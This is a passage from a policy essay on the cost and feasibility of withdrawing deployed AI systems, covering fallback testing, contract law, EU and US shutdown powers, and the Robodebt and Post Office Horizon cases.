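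But the firm sets its own tolerance, chooses the scenarios and carries out the tests, some of which may be on paper. It may also assume that the disruption will end. A bank that expects its supplier to restore the AI within four hours can stay within a two-day limit without any fallback. The test would be much more informative about withdrawal if the bank had to assume the AI would never be restored.

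Shelby also objects that firms usually express a tolerance as a length of time, which doesn't capture a decline in the quality of an AI's answers. In his example, a lender starts serving a new type of customer whom its credit-scoring model misjudges. Every applicant gets a prompt answer, so the lender never breaches its time limit. He proposes that firms also decide in advance how many wrong answers count as a failure. Otherwise, managers may argue about whether to start the fallback while customers receive bad decisions.

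### The gravel under the water

Courts had to make a similar distinction long before AI. *Mineral Park Land Co. v. Howard* (Sloss, 1916), a California Supreme Court opinion, concerned a dispute between a landowner and the builders of a concrete bridge in South Pasadena. The builders had agreed in 1911 to take gravel from the landowner's property. They took the gravel above the water level and got the rest elsewhere, because extracting the gravel below it would have cost ten to twelve times as much, according to Legal Realist's summary of the case. The landowner sued and won $3,650 in the lower court.

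The Supreme Court reversed that judgment in part. Casebriefs' *Mineral Park Land Co. v. Howard* gives the rule that something is legally impossible if people could do it only "at an excessive and unreasonable cost". The builders could have extracted the gravel with enough money, so by the time-based test the task was costly but not impossible. The court, however, was deciding whether to hold the builders to their promise.

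The rule doesn't excuse everyone who finds a contract more expensive than expected. In a later case about a business whose employees refused to handle a dairy producer's milk, the California Supreme Court set the standard at "extreme and unreasonable difficulty, expense, injury, or loss". The party asking to be excused has to prove it. The court also released Los Angeles from contracts with the city of Vernon because performing them would have involved unreasonable expense that the parties had "not contemplated".

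Suppose the insurer has a contract to settle another company's claims and then loses its AI. A handler who earns $60,000 a year and settles 50 claims a day for 250 days costs $4.80 a claim. If the AI cost 40 cents a claim, settling claims by hand costs 12 times as much, a ratio similar to the one that excused the bridge builders. Yet the insurer might be able to hire the handlers within a month. When an AI is very cheap, doing its work by hand can look impossible by the standard of contract law even when it is feasible.

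A judge would probably look beyond the ratio. The insurer would have to prove that it couldn't buy another AI, because any practicable way of settling the claims would be enough. It would also struggle to argue that nobody could have expected the AI to disappear, especially if the insurer had dismissed 80 handlers who might have done the AI's work. The decision would usually come after the claims had gone unpaid, too late to help the people waiting for money.

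Contract law has a separate doctrine, called frustration, for promises that people can still keep but that no longer serve their purpose. The California Supreme Court distinguished it from impossibility in *Lloyd v. Murphy* (1944). For example, if a regulator bans an AI that a hospital subscribes to, the hospital can still pay the subscription, but it would be paying for software it isn't allowed to use.

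### Powers to order a withdrawal

Under DORA, national authorities can, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend their use of a critical supplier's service or end the contract. The authorities must first consider whether this would endanger the continuity of a firm's business despite the firm's own efforts, and they must give the firm "the necessary period of time" to carry out its exit plan.

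When an AI system breaks the EU AI Act's rules, Perez explains, a national authority must require the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. Recall includes "taking out of service or disabling the use" of a system that customers already have. Authorities can also act against a system that follows the rules but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

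If an authority gave the insurer's supplier fifteen working days, or about three weeks, before disabling the system, the insurer would have 51 days (21 days' notice plus 30 days' tolerance time) to complete training that takes 180. It would have to rely on the supplier correcting the fault or on a rival's system being available. Perez mentions no duty on the authority to find out first what the system's users would do without it. Acting quickly may be right if the system is injuring people, but the authority would be doing so without knowing what harm the withdrawal would cause.

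The European Commission can require the supplier of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A supplier that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The order could affect every hospital and bank whose software uses the model, including those that don't know their software depends on it.

Perez's main complaint is that these powers do not extend to a running system. High-risk systems will need a stop button, but no public authority has the power to press it. The organisation using the system must decide when to suspend it, but it relies on the supplier's instructions and has no independent way to discover a risk. Most of the duties for high-risk systems have been postponed to December 2027 or August 2028.

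Of the 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI that Perez surveyed, seven contain a binding requirement to stop something, and only those in the EU, South Korea and Vietnam apply to systems in operation. South Korea's ministries can demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, unless the recipient has "good cause" to refuse. A hospital that couldn't treat patients without the system might argue that it had good cause. Vietnam gives AI systems that were already running 12 months to comply with its new law, or 18 months in healthcare, education and finance, perhaps because its legislators expected withdrawal to be hardest there. Its authorities can suspend a dangerous system sooner.

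More legal powers would probably help to stop harmful AI systems. Perez had two language models classify some 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI. In about 80 per cent of the 1,213 he kept, nobody stopped the system. In 632 cases a stop was possible but didn't happen, and 506 of those mainly lacked legal authority rather than a technical means. That proportion depends heavily on his decision to count deepfakes and similar material as a legal problem. In cases involving physical harm or AI agents, which act on other systems by themselves, the technical means was usually missing.

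### The American shutdown bills

The United States has no general law for stopping AI systems, and the government used export controls to remove Fable 5. Members of Congress introduced several bills between July and September 2026, but none had become law by early October.

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on 23 July by the Democrat Ted Lieu with a Republican co-sponsor, would go furthest. It would require large developers to be able to cut off users or shut a system down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so after a serious incident. A developer could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The bill went to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity.

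Perez notes that the bill addresses what happens to users. The Secretary would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and whether to require measures such as moving a dependent operation "to a backup system or an earlier version". This is closer to a fallback requirement than anything in the AI Act, which only permits backup plans as a way of making a system robust. But an earlier version is still AI, and the duty would fall on developers, who don't employ the people, such as a hospital's nurses, who might have to do the work without AI.

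ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* describes the other proposals. The Stop Rogue AI Act of 15 September would have the government's standards institute write guidance on controlling AI agents. Tom Kean Jr, a Republican congressman, introduced an AI Emergency Button Act on 24 September, eight days after the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate bill of the same name. According to ITPro, it could be months before the president signed any of them.

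### Does any law require a service to work without AI?

Perez proposes a duty to sustain essential services during an AI-related interruption, and claims that neither continuity law nor AI law now imposes one. The continuity rules he cites are American and cover health records, electricity grids and banks.

Perez's claim is too broad for finance in Britain and the EU. A British bank whose AI supplier fails must keep its important services within their impact tolerances, and the rule applies whether the failed technology is an AI or a database. According to the Bank of England's *Operational resilience*, the regulators aim to ensure that firms can "continue to deliver" such services. The EU's DORA requires contingency measures as well as an exit plan. Perez doesn't discuss either set of rules in making the claim.

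He is right on the narrower point that none of the rules he cites requires an organisation to be able to work without AI. The British and EU rules don't require it either. A bank can satisfy them with a second AI supplier. That may be the cheapest way to comply, but it wouldn't help if every model of the type the bank uses proved unsafe.

Neither set of financial rules covers hospitals, whose tolerance time can be minutes. Some countries may have continuity duties for hospitals that Perez didn't examine, so his survey can't rule out such laws. But a hospital could easily meet a duty to have an emergency plan just by writing one, so it is more useful to ask whether the law requires anyone to test the plan.

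### Staffed, competent and exercised

Under Shelby's test, a fallback that relies on people must have enough of them, and they must still be able to do the work without the AI and practise it regularly. He argues that a fallback an organisation has documented but not resourced "is not a control", and that managers who find one should treat it as a serious failing.

An organisation with scale dependence fails the test because it has too few staff, and one with skill dependence fails because its staff lack the competence. Practising without the AI keeps staff competent and lets managers see that they are. A manager who has watched staff settle claims for a day without the AI doesn't have to judge their competence by their job titles.

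Shelby doesn't specify how many people are enough or how often they should practise, and he describes his classification as qualitative. An organisation could base these numbers on its own minimum service. For example, the insurer could switch off the AI for one day every three months and count how many claims its handlers settled correctly. If they managed 6,000, it would pass for that day, but it wouldn't know whether they could keep up the pace for a month. The handlers would also need working software and procedures, which the three conditions leave out.

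An organisation can fail Shelby's test and still be able to withdraw its AI. The insurer fails today but could stop using its AI with 150 days' notice. The test is therefore best for cases where an organisation loses its AI suddenly and has to manage with the people it has. For a planned withdrawal, a regulator should also ask how long it would take to meet the three conditions.

### How many organisations could pass?

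No regulator appears to have published a survey of how many organisations could pass such a test. The Bank of England and the FCA have surveyed the use of AI in finance, and Shelby reports that about three-quarters of firms were using it by November 2024. This figure indicates how many firms might need a fallback but doesn't measure how many have one.

The closest figure, cited by ITPro, comes from a July report by the software company Kiteworks. Of 459 security and compliance professionals, 79 per cent said that their organisation had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks had forecast 60 per cent. The 79 per cent figure does not measure whether organisations could do an agent's work after switching it off.

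Hospitals seem more confident. In *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems*, Bruce (2026) reports that health IT leaders say they design a way to switch off an AI tool before they launch it. This is sensible, but the leaders were describing their own practice, and a plan made before launch can't show what staff will be able to do after three years of using the tool.

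Such self-reports are more credible when people admit a weakness than when they deny one. Respondents have little reason to claim falsely that they lack a shutdown procedure, although a survey by a company that sells security products may attract worried respondents. Someone who reports no problems may be protecting a budget or, like the Finnish accountants, may not have noticed that a skill has been lost.

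A better survey would ask for checkable facts: when staff last did the work without the AI, how many cases they handled, how many they got wrong, and how many of those staff still work there. Many organisations would have to answer "never" to the first question. British financial firms already have to record their resilience tests and hand over the records on request, so the FCA could compile some of these answers without a questionnaire. It could then check a few by asking firms to run a service for a day without its AI, keeping the system on standby in case customers were about to suffer serious harm.

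## Who bears the cost of reversing a deployment

Who pays for a withdrawal affects whether it happens, because people deciding whether to remove a system tend to compare only the costs they would bear themselves. If removing an AI would cost a hospital £2 million and keeping it would do £5 million of harm to patients who never sue, the hospital is financially better off keeping it.

Most of the bills go first to the organisation that was using the system, which then passes on what it can.

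| Cost | Who usually pays first | Who may pay in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement system | The organisation using the AI | Its customers, or taxpayers if it is a public body |
| Recertification | The contractor or the new supplier | The customer, through a higher price |
| Rehiring and training | The organisation | Other employers, if it hires away their staff |
| Lost output | The organisation and its overworked staff | Customers who wait longer or go without |
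| Lost sales | The old supplier | Its investors and employees |
| Compensation for past harm | Whoever a court or government holds responsible | Taxpayers, or the victims if nobody pays them |

Workers can lose out both when an employer adopts an AI system and when it withdraws the system. Those who lose their jobs to the system don't recover their lost wages after its withdrawal, even if the employer rehires them. Workers who keep their jobs may have spent months developing their own ways of working around the system, and they have to develop new ones once it is gone.

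The table leaves out the cost of keeping a harmful system, which often falls on people who had no part in choosing it.

### Robodebt and the cost of not stopping

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a simple automated calculation rather than modern AI, but it left unusually good records of who paid. The Department of Human Services developed it to recover overpaid benefits and relied heavily on "income averaging", according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). Income averaging spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year, although benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, and so to owe money.

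The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it running until November 2019. About 450,000 people were affected, according to *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (Garbutt-Young). Some went without food, and some died by suicide.

Robodebt was part of a package of measures meant to save A$1.5 billion over five years, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. The government spent about A$971 million on setting up, running, suspending and winding back the scheme, or A$565 million after subtracting the savings. A minister read out these Royal Commission figures in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. The figures don't separate the cost of removing the scheme from the cost of running it.

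Compensation came in two rounds. The first paid A$112 million in 2022, and more than half of recipients got less than A$300. On 23 June 2026, the Federal Court approved another A$475 million, plus A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The A$475 million averages A$3,800 for each of the roughly 125,000 registered claimants. Those who choose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028 for their money.

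Garbutt-Young puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That probably includes refunded or cancelled debts, which shouldn't count as a cost of reversal because the government had no right to the money. Taxpayers did bear the cost of the lawyers, the administrators and the A$30 million inquiry.

The department had built the scheme itself, so it had no supplier to bargain with and could stop raising these debts whenever it chose. Stopping in early 2017 would have spared everyone who later received a false debt notice. The officials who kept the scheme running weren't harmed by the delay, and the judge who approved the settlement described them as "insulated and detached" from its consequences.

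### Ordering a withdrawal without paying for it

An authority that orders someone else to withdraw a system seldom pays for it, so it too can ignore part of the cost. The Pentagon's order to remove Claude imposed costs across its supply chain, and nobody appears to have published a total. Joe Saunders, the contractor who expected recertification to take 12 to 18 months, told Military Times that replacing the models was "a substantial cost" and "a loss of productivity". Business Standard's *Anthropic tells judge billions of dollars at stake* reports that Microsoft warned the court of significant removal costs for government suppliers, some of whom might have no alternative to Anthropic's products. Microsoft had mixed interests, since it owns stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

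Lockheed Martin, however, expected "minimal impacts" because it didn't depend on any single model supplier, according to *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026). If Lockheed was right, a contractor's earlier purchasing decisions greatly affected how much the order cost it.

Anthropic gave more figures. Business Standard's *Anthropic says Pentagon blacklisting could hit sales, harm reputation* lists them from the company's court filings:

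- It expected to lose more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue from existing and expected Defense Department contracts.
- A partner switched to a rival's model for work at the Food and Drug Administration, which removed more than $100 million of expected revenue.
- One financial technology customer halved a $10 million contract, and another customer paused a contract worth $15 million.
- Across the whole business, the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

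Anthropic made these estimates in March while asking judges to block the order, so it had reason to make them large. Its lawyers gave a range from hundreds of millions of dollars to several billion, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks appeals court stay of Pentagon supply-chain risk designation*. The dispute also brought Anthropic customers, with more than a million people a day signing up for Claude in the first week of March. The final loss is uncertain because the company has since asked the appeals court to reconsider its ruling for the Pentagon, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

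Adding Anthropic's lost sales to the contractors' costs would probably overstate the total cost of the withdrawal. Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced a deal to supply classified military systems, so presumably much of the money Anthropic lost went to a rival. But nobody gained an equivalent benefit from the time contractors spent finding, removing and replacing Claude.

Contractors may be able to recover some of these costs. Under American procurement rules, a company whose costs rise because the government changes a contract can often claim an "equitable adjustment" to the price. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, advised contractors to state whether removing Anthropic's products would affect cost or schedule. It also warned that some of the certifications they were being asked to sign went further than their contracts required. A contractor that does more than its contract requires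 may struggle to recover the extra cost. Small subcontractors are in a weaker position because they usually have to claim through the company that hired them. Taxpayers pay for the claims that succeed, and the contractors' owners bear any costs that aren't recovered.

A good argument against compensating a company for withdrawing a dangerous system is that it shouldn't profit from selling a harmful product and then again from withdrawing it. But this doesn't apply to customers who bought the product in good faith, or to a dispute over terms of use like the Pentagon's. An authority that pays nothing may order withdrawals too readily, while one that must pay from its own budget may leave a dangerous system running. Funding compensation from general taxation would reduce the second risk, but it would also give the authority less reason to consider the expense.

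### One firm's savings and its sector's loss

A firm that replaces staff with AI keeps all the savings on their wages. It bears only part of the cost of having fewer trained people, because those people could also have worked for its competitors or taught those competitors' recruits. Economists call the part that falls on others an externality.

Suppose that training a junior costs a firm $60,000, after subtracting the value of the routine work she does while learning. Once trained, she brings whichever firm employs her $150,000 more than it pays her. She has an even chance of leaving for a competitor as soon as she is trained, so the firm expects to gain $75,000, which is more than the training costs. Then an AI takes over the routine work. The junior's work no longer offsets part of the cost of training her, which rises to $100,000. The firm now expects to lose $25,000 and stops training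 juniors, although the sector as a whole would still gain $50,000 from each one trained.

The economist Gary Becker argued that workers should be willing to pay for general skills themselves, by accepting low wages while they learn, because they can take those skills to any employer. This works in some professions. But many beginners can't live on the wages they would have to accept, and minimum wages limit how low pay can go. Beginners also can't know whether AI will have made a skill unnecessary by the time they have learned it.

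Withdrawing an AI system can also hurt firms that behaved responsibly. If one bank has kept a team practised in working without the system and nine others have not, the nine can offer that team higher salaries as soon as they need it. The first bank will then have paid for years to maintain a fallback for its rivals. A bank that expects this has less reason to keep such a team.

There is no good estimate of this loss. The 19 per cent gap in young people's employment in exposed occupations, whatever its cause, doesn't measure how many future experts a sector will lack. The externality is smaller where a skill is useful only inside one company, because competitors would have little reason to hire for it.

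### When the supplier is hard to replace

The economist Oliver Williamson explained how a supplier that wins a contract in open competition can still gain power over the buyer. The buyer can choose among many bidders before signing, but switching costs then tie it to the winner. Williamson called this change the "fundamental transformation". No contract covers every future event, so the two sides eventually have to renegotiate. The supplier can then demand part of what the buyer would lose by leaving, which is known as hold-up.

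Besides holding out for a higher price, a supplier may resist an independent inspection of its model, refuse liability for mistakes or be slow to hand over data. A hospital has little power to bargain over any of these if it can't credibly threaten to leave.

The Pentagon accused Anthropic of something similar, "restricting the lawful use of a critical capability". But Anthropic was refusing to drop existing restrictions, and the Pentagon threatened the company's business with other customers. Williamson's argument also applies to powerful buyers, and this case fits hold-up by the buyer at least as well as hold-up by the seller.

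Buyers can protect themselves by acquiring the right to change a system without the supplier's help. *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (Business Law Today, 2026) reports that the Defense Department published a guide to acquiring such rights for military AI in August 2025 and was in dispute with Anthropic within five months. These rights are worth less when the system runs on a rented model, because a buyer who owns the surrounding software still doesn't own the model.

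Few companies may be willing to bid for the maintenance of an old system. Britain's Police National Computer, a database launched in 1974, runs on a Fujitsu mainframe. Clubic's *Le Royaume-Uni paie 9,5 millions de livres pour maintenir un système* reports that nobody responded when the government consulted the market about maintaining it, so the government paid Fujitsu £9.5 million for the year to March 2027. The replacement was due in 2020 but still works only in part, so the government is paying to run both systems.

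### Horizon: 27 years with one supplier

The best-documented case also involves a Fujitsu system, Horizon, which UK Post Office branches use for sales and accounts. Horizon is conventional software, not AI. Its faults made money appear to be missing from branches. More than 900 of the sub-postmasters who ran them faced wrongful prosecution, according to the BBC's *Post Office Horizon IT contract extended for another year*. Many others covered the supposed losses with their own money.

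The Post Office signed the contract in 1999 and began looking for new suppliers in 2012. Asian Trader reports that it has since spent more than £600 million on bridging and extension contracts. It did not own all of the software, and bought some of the rights only in 2023, for £10 million. A 2021 amendment added a process for giving the Post Office access to specified Fujitsu intellectual property and helping it move to another supplier. The Post Office could have demanded such terms before signing in 1999, when it had far more bargaining power.

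In November 2025 the Post Office extended the contract by another year, to March 2027, for £41 million. In its notice, *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (2025), it argued that "a change of contractor cannot be made for technical reasons". Horizon combines five systems in one and uses outdated programming languages, and no product on the market could replace it without significant development. Six months later the Post Office chose Accenture to take over running Horizon, so a change of contractor was possible, but not before the old contract expired.

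The notice also justifies the extension on the grounds that it is worth only 4.8 per cent of the contract's original value of about £847 million, far below the 50 per cent limit in the procurement rules. But the contract's total value had by then reached £2.479 billion, nearly three times the original. A series of modest renewals can therefore add up to a very large bill.

None of this proves that Fujitsu overcharged. Hold-up explains why the Post Office had no other supplier at each renewal, but not what a fair price would have been. The Post Office would have had to pay somebody to run Horizon, and its own failed projects prolonged its dependence on Fujitsu. The BBC's *Post Office paid Fujitsu £95m to extend Horizon* reports that it bought one £16 million extension after an attempt to move to a new cloud provider failed. TechRadar's *Post Office confirms end of in-house NBIT system* reports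 that it later gave up on building its own replacement.

Taxpayers have paid most of the compensation. By 30 September 2026, the redress schemes had paid about £1.731 billion to over 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. As of July, Fujitsu had paid the victims nothing directly but was discussing a contribution with the government, according to LBC's *Fujitsu allowed to bid for Government contracts despite Horizon fallout*. The Horizon contract has earned the company more than £2.5 billion, according to an estimate in Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon replacement for third time*.

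The Post Office could have stopped treating Horizon's figures as proof of theft while still using the software to sell stamps, so the difficulty of replacing it doesn't excuse the prosecutions. The wrongful convictions date from 1999 to 2015, and branches still use versions of the system today. An organisation that can't remove a faulty system entirely may still be able to stop using it where it does the most damage.

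The replacement is under way but far from finished. Accenture's contract is worth £322.8 million, and an American company, OneView Commerce, will supply new tills for £169.2 million. OneView Commerce (2026) announced on 24 August that it had signed its contract, which it valued at £141 million before tax. Branches will get the new system in phases, but the timetable was still being drawn up. The Post Office has warned that it may need Fujitsu for six to 12 months after March 2027.

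### Paying for the exit in advance

The EU's Data Act limits one part of the cost, the fees that cloud providers charge customers for switching. From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge these fees at all, including for transferring data out. Until then, they may charge no more than the switch costs them. Providers can require at most two months' notice, and then normally have 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if 30 days is technically unfeasible. The rules probably cover many AI products that customers rent as a cloud service.

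However, the Act bans only the provider's switching charges. Suppose a hospital would have paid £20,000 in fees to move its data out, and must spend £400,000 on retraining staff and checking the new system. With the fees banned, it still pays over 95 per cent of the total. Providers may also charge penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early. And the ban doesn't apply to services built mostly for one customer, which are often the hardest to leave. The ban should make hold-up somewhat less common among standard products, but it would have done little for a buyer in the Post Office's position.

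A second approach is to fund the exit plans that financial firms already have to write. Suppose leaving a system would cost a bank £3 million, and the bank sets aside £300,000 a year for ten years. If it has to leave after two years, it will have only £600,000. A funded plan therefore needs a guarantee to cover the shortfall in the early years, perhaps from a parent company or an insurer.

Suppliers could post a bond that customers could claim if the supplier collapsed or refused to help them leave. American coal-mining companies post bonds so that money is available to restore the land if they go bankrupt. The bond may be set too low, because a supplier will argue for a low figure and an official who accepts it may have left the job by the time anyone discovers the shortfall.

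Insurance could spread the cost over many organisations, and an insurer might charge less to a hospital that had tested its fallback. But insurers depend on their customers not all claiming at once, and if a model used by a thousand hospitals turned out to be unsafe, all of the hospitals would claim in the same week.

All these arrangements can make an unaffordable withdrawal possible, but the money can't supply a missing capability overnight.

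Paid practice without AI addresses that problem. If radiologists worked one day in 20 without their AI and got through a third fewer scans that day, the department would lose about 1.7 per cent of its output. Nobody knows whether one day in 20 is enough, so the hospital would have to test the doctors and adjust the schedule. Other hospitals benefit from a supply of practised radiologists, so there is a case for sharing the cost. A levy on every hospital that uses such tools could reimburse those that keep their staff in practice, which would make it harder for one hospital to save money at the others' expense.

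### Would this make useful systems too expensive?

All of these measures cost money, and suppliers and buyers will pass on some of the cost. If an AI tool finds cancers that doctors miss, any measure that delays its purchase could lead to deaths. Bonds would also favour large suppliers. A start-up with £2 million can't post a £3 million bond, and if it stays out of the market, buyers have fewer alternatives and hold-up gets worse.

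The cost of withdrawing a system exists whether or not anyone plans for it. Without a plan, it falls on the people least able to avoid it when the system fails, as it did on sub-postmasters and benefit claimants. Charging for it in advance also gives buyers a reason to choose systems that are cheaper to withdraw. If a hospital has a one in ten chance of needing £3 million to withdraw a system over ten years, fair insurance would cost about £30,000 a year before the insurer's expenses. If the system saves the hospital £1 million a year, the hospital can easily afford that.

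This answers the objection only for valuable systems. A tool that saves £20,000 a year would no longer be worth buying, even though it would probably never have needed replacing in a hurry. Bonds and compulsory reserves also tie up more money than the expected loss, and regulators who have just seen a scandal are likely to demand too much.

It therefore makes sense to limit these duties to functions where people would suffer irreparable harm without a working service, and to let small suppliers buy a guarantee instead of posting cash. A restaurant that uses AI to translate its menu needs no exit fund. An emergency department that uses AI to sort patients should pay for its nurses to practise without it, even if that makes the tool more expensive, because an insurance payout would come too late to help patients waiting for care.
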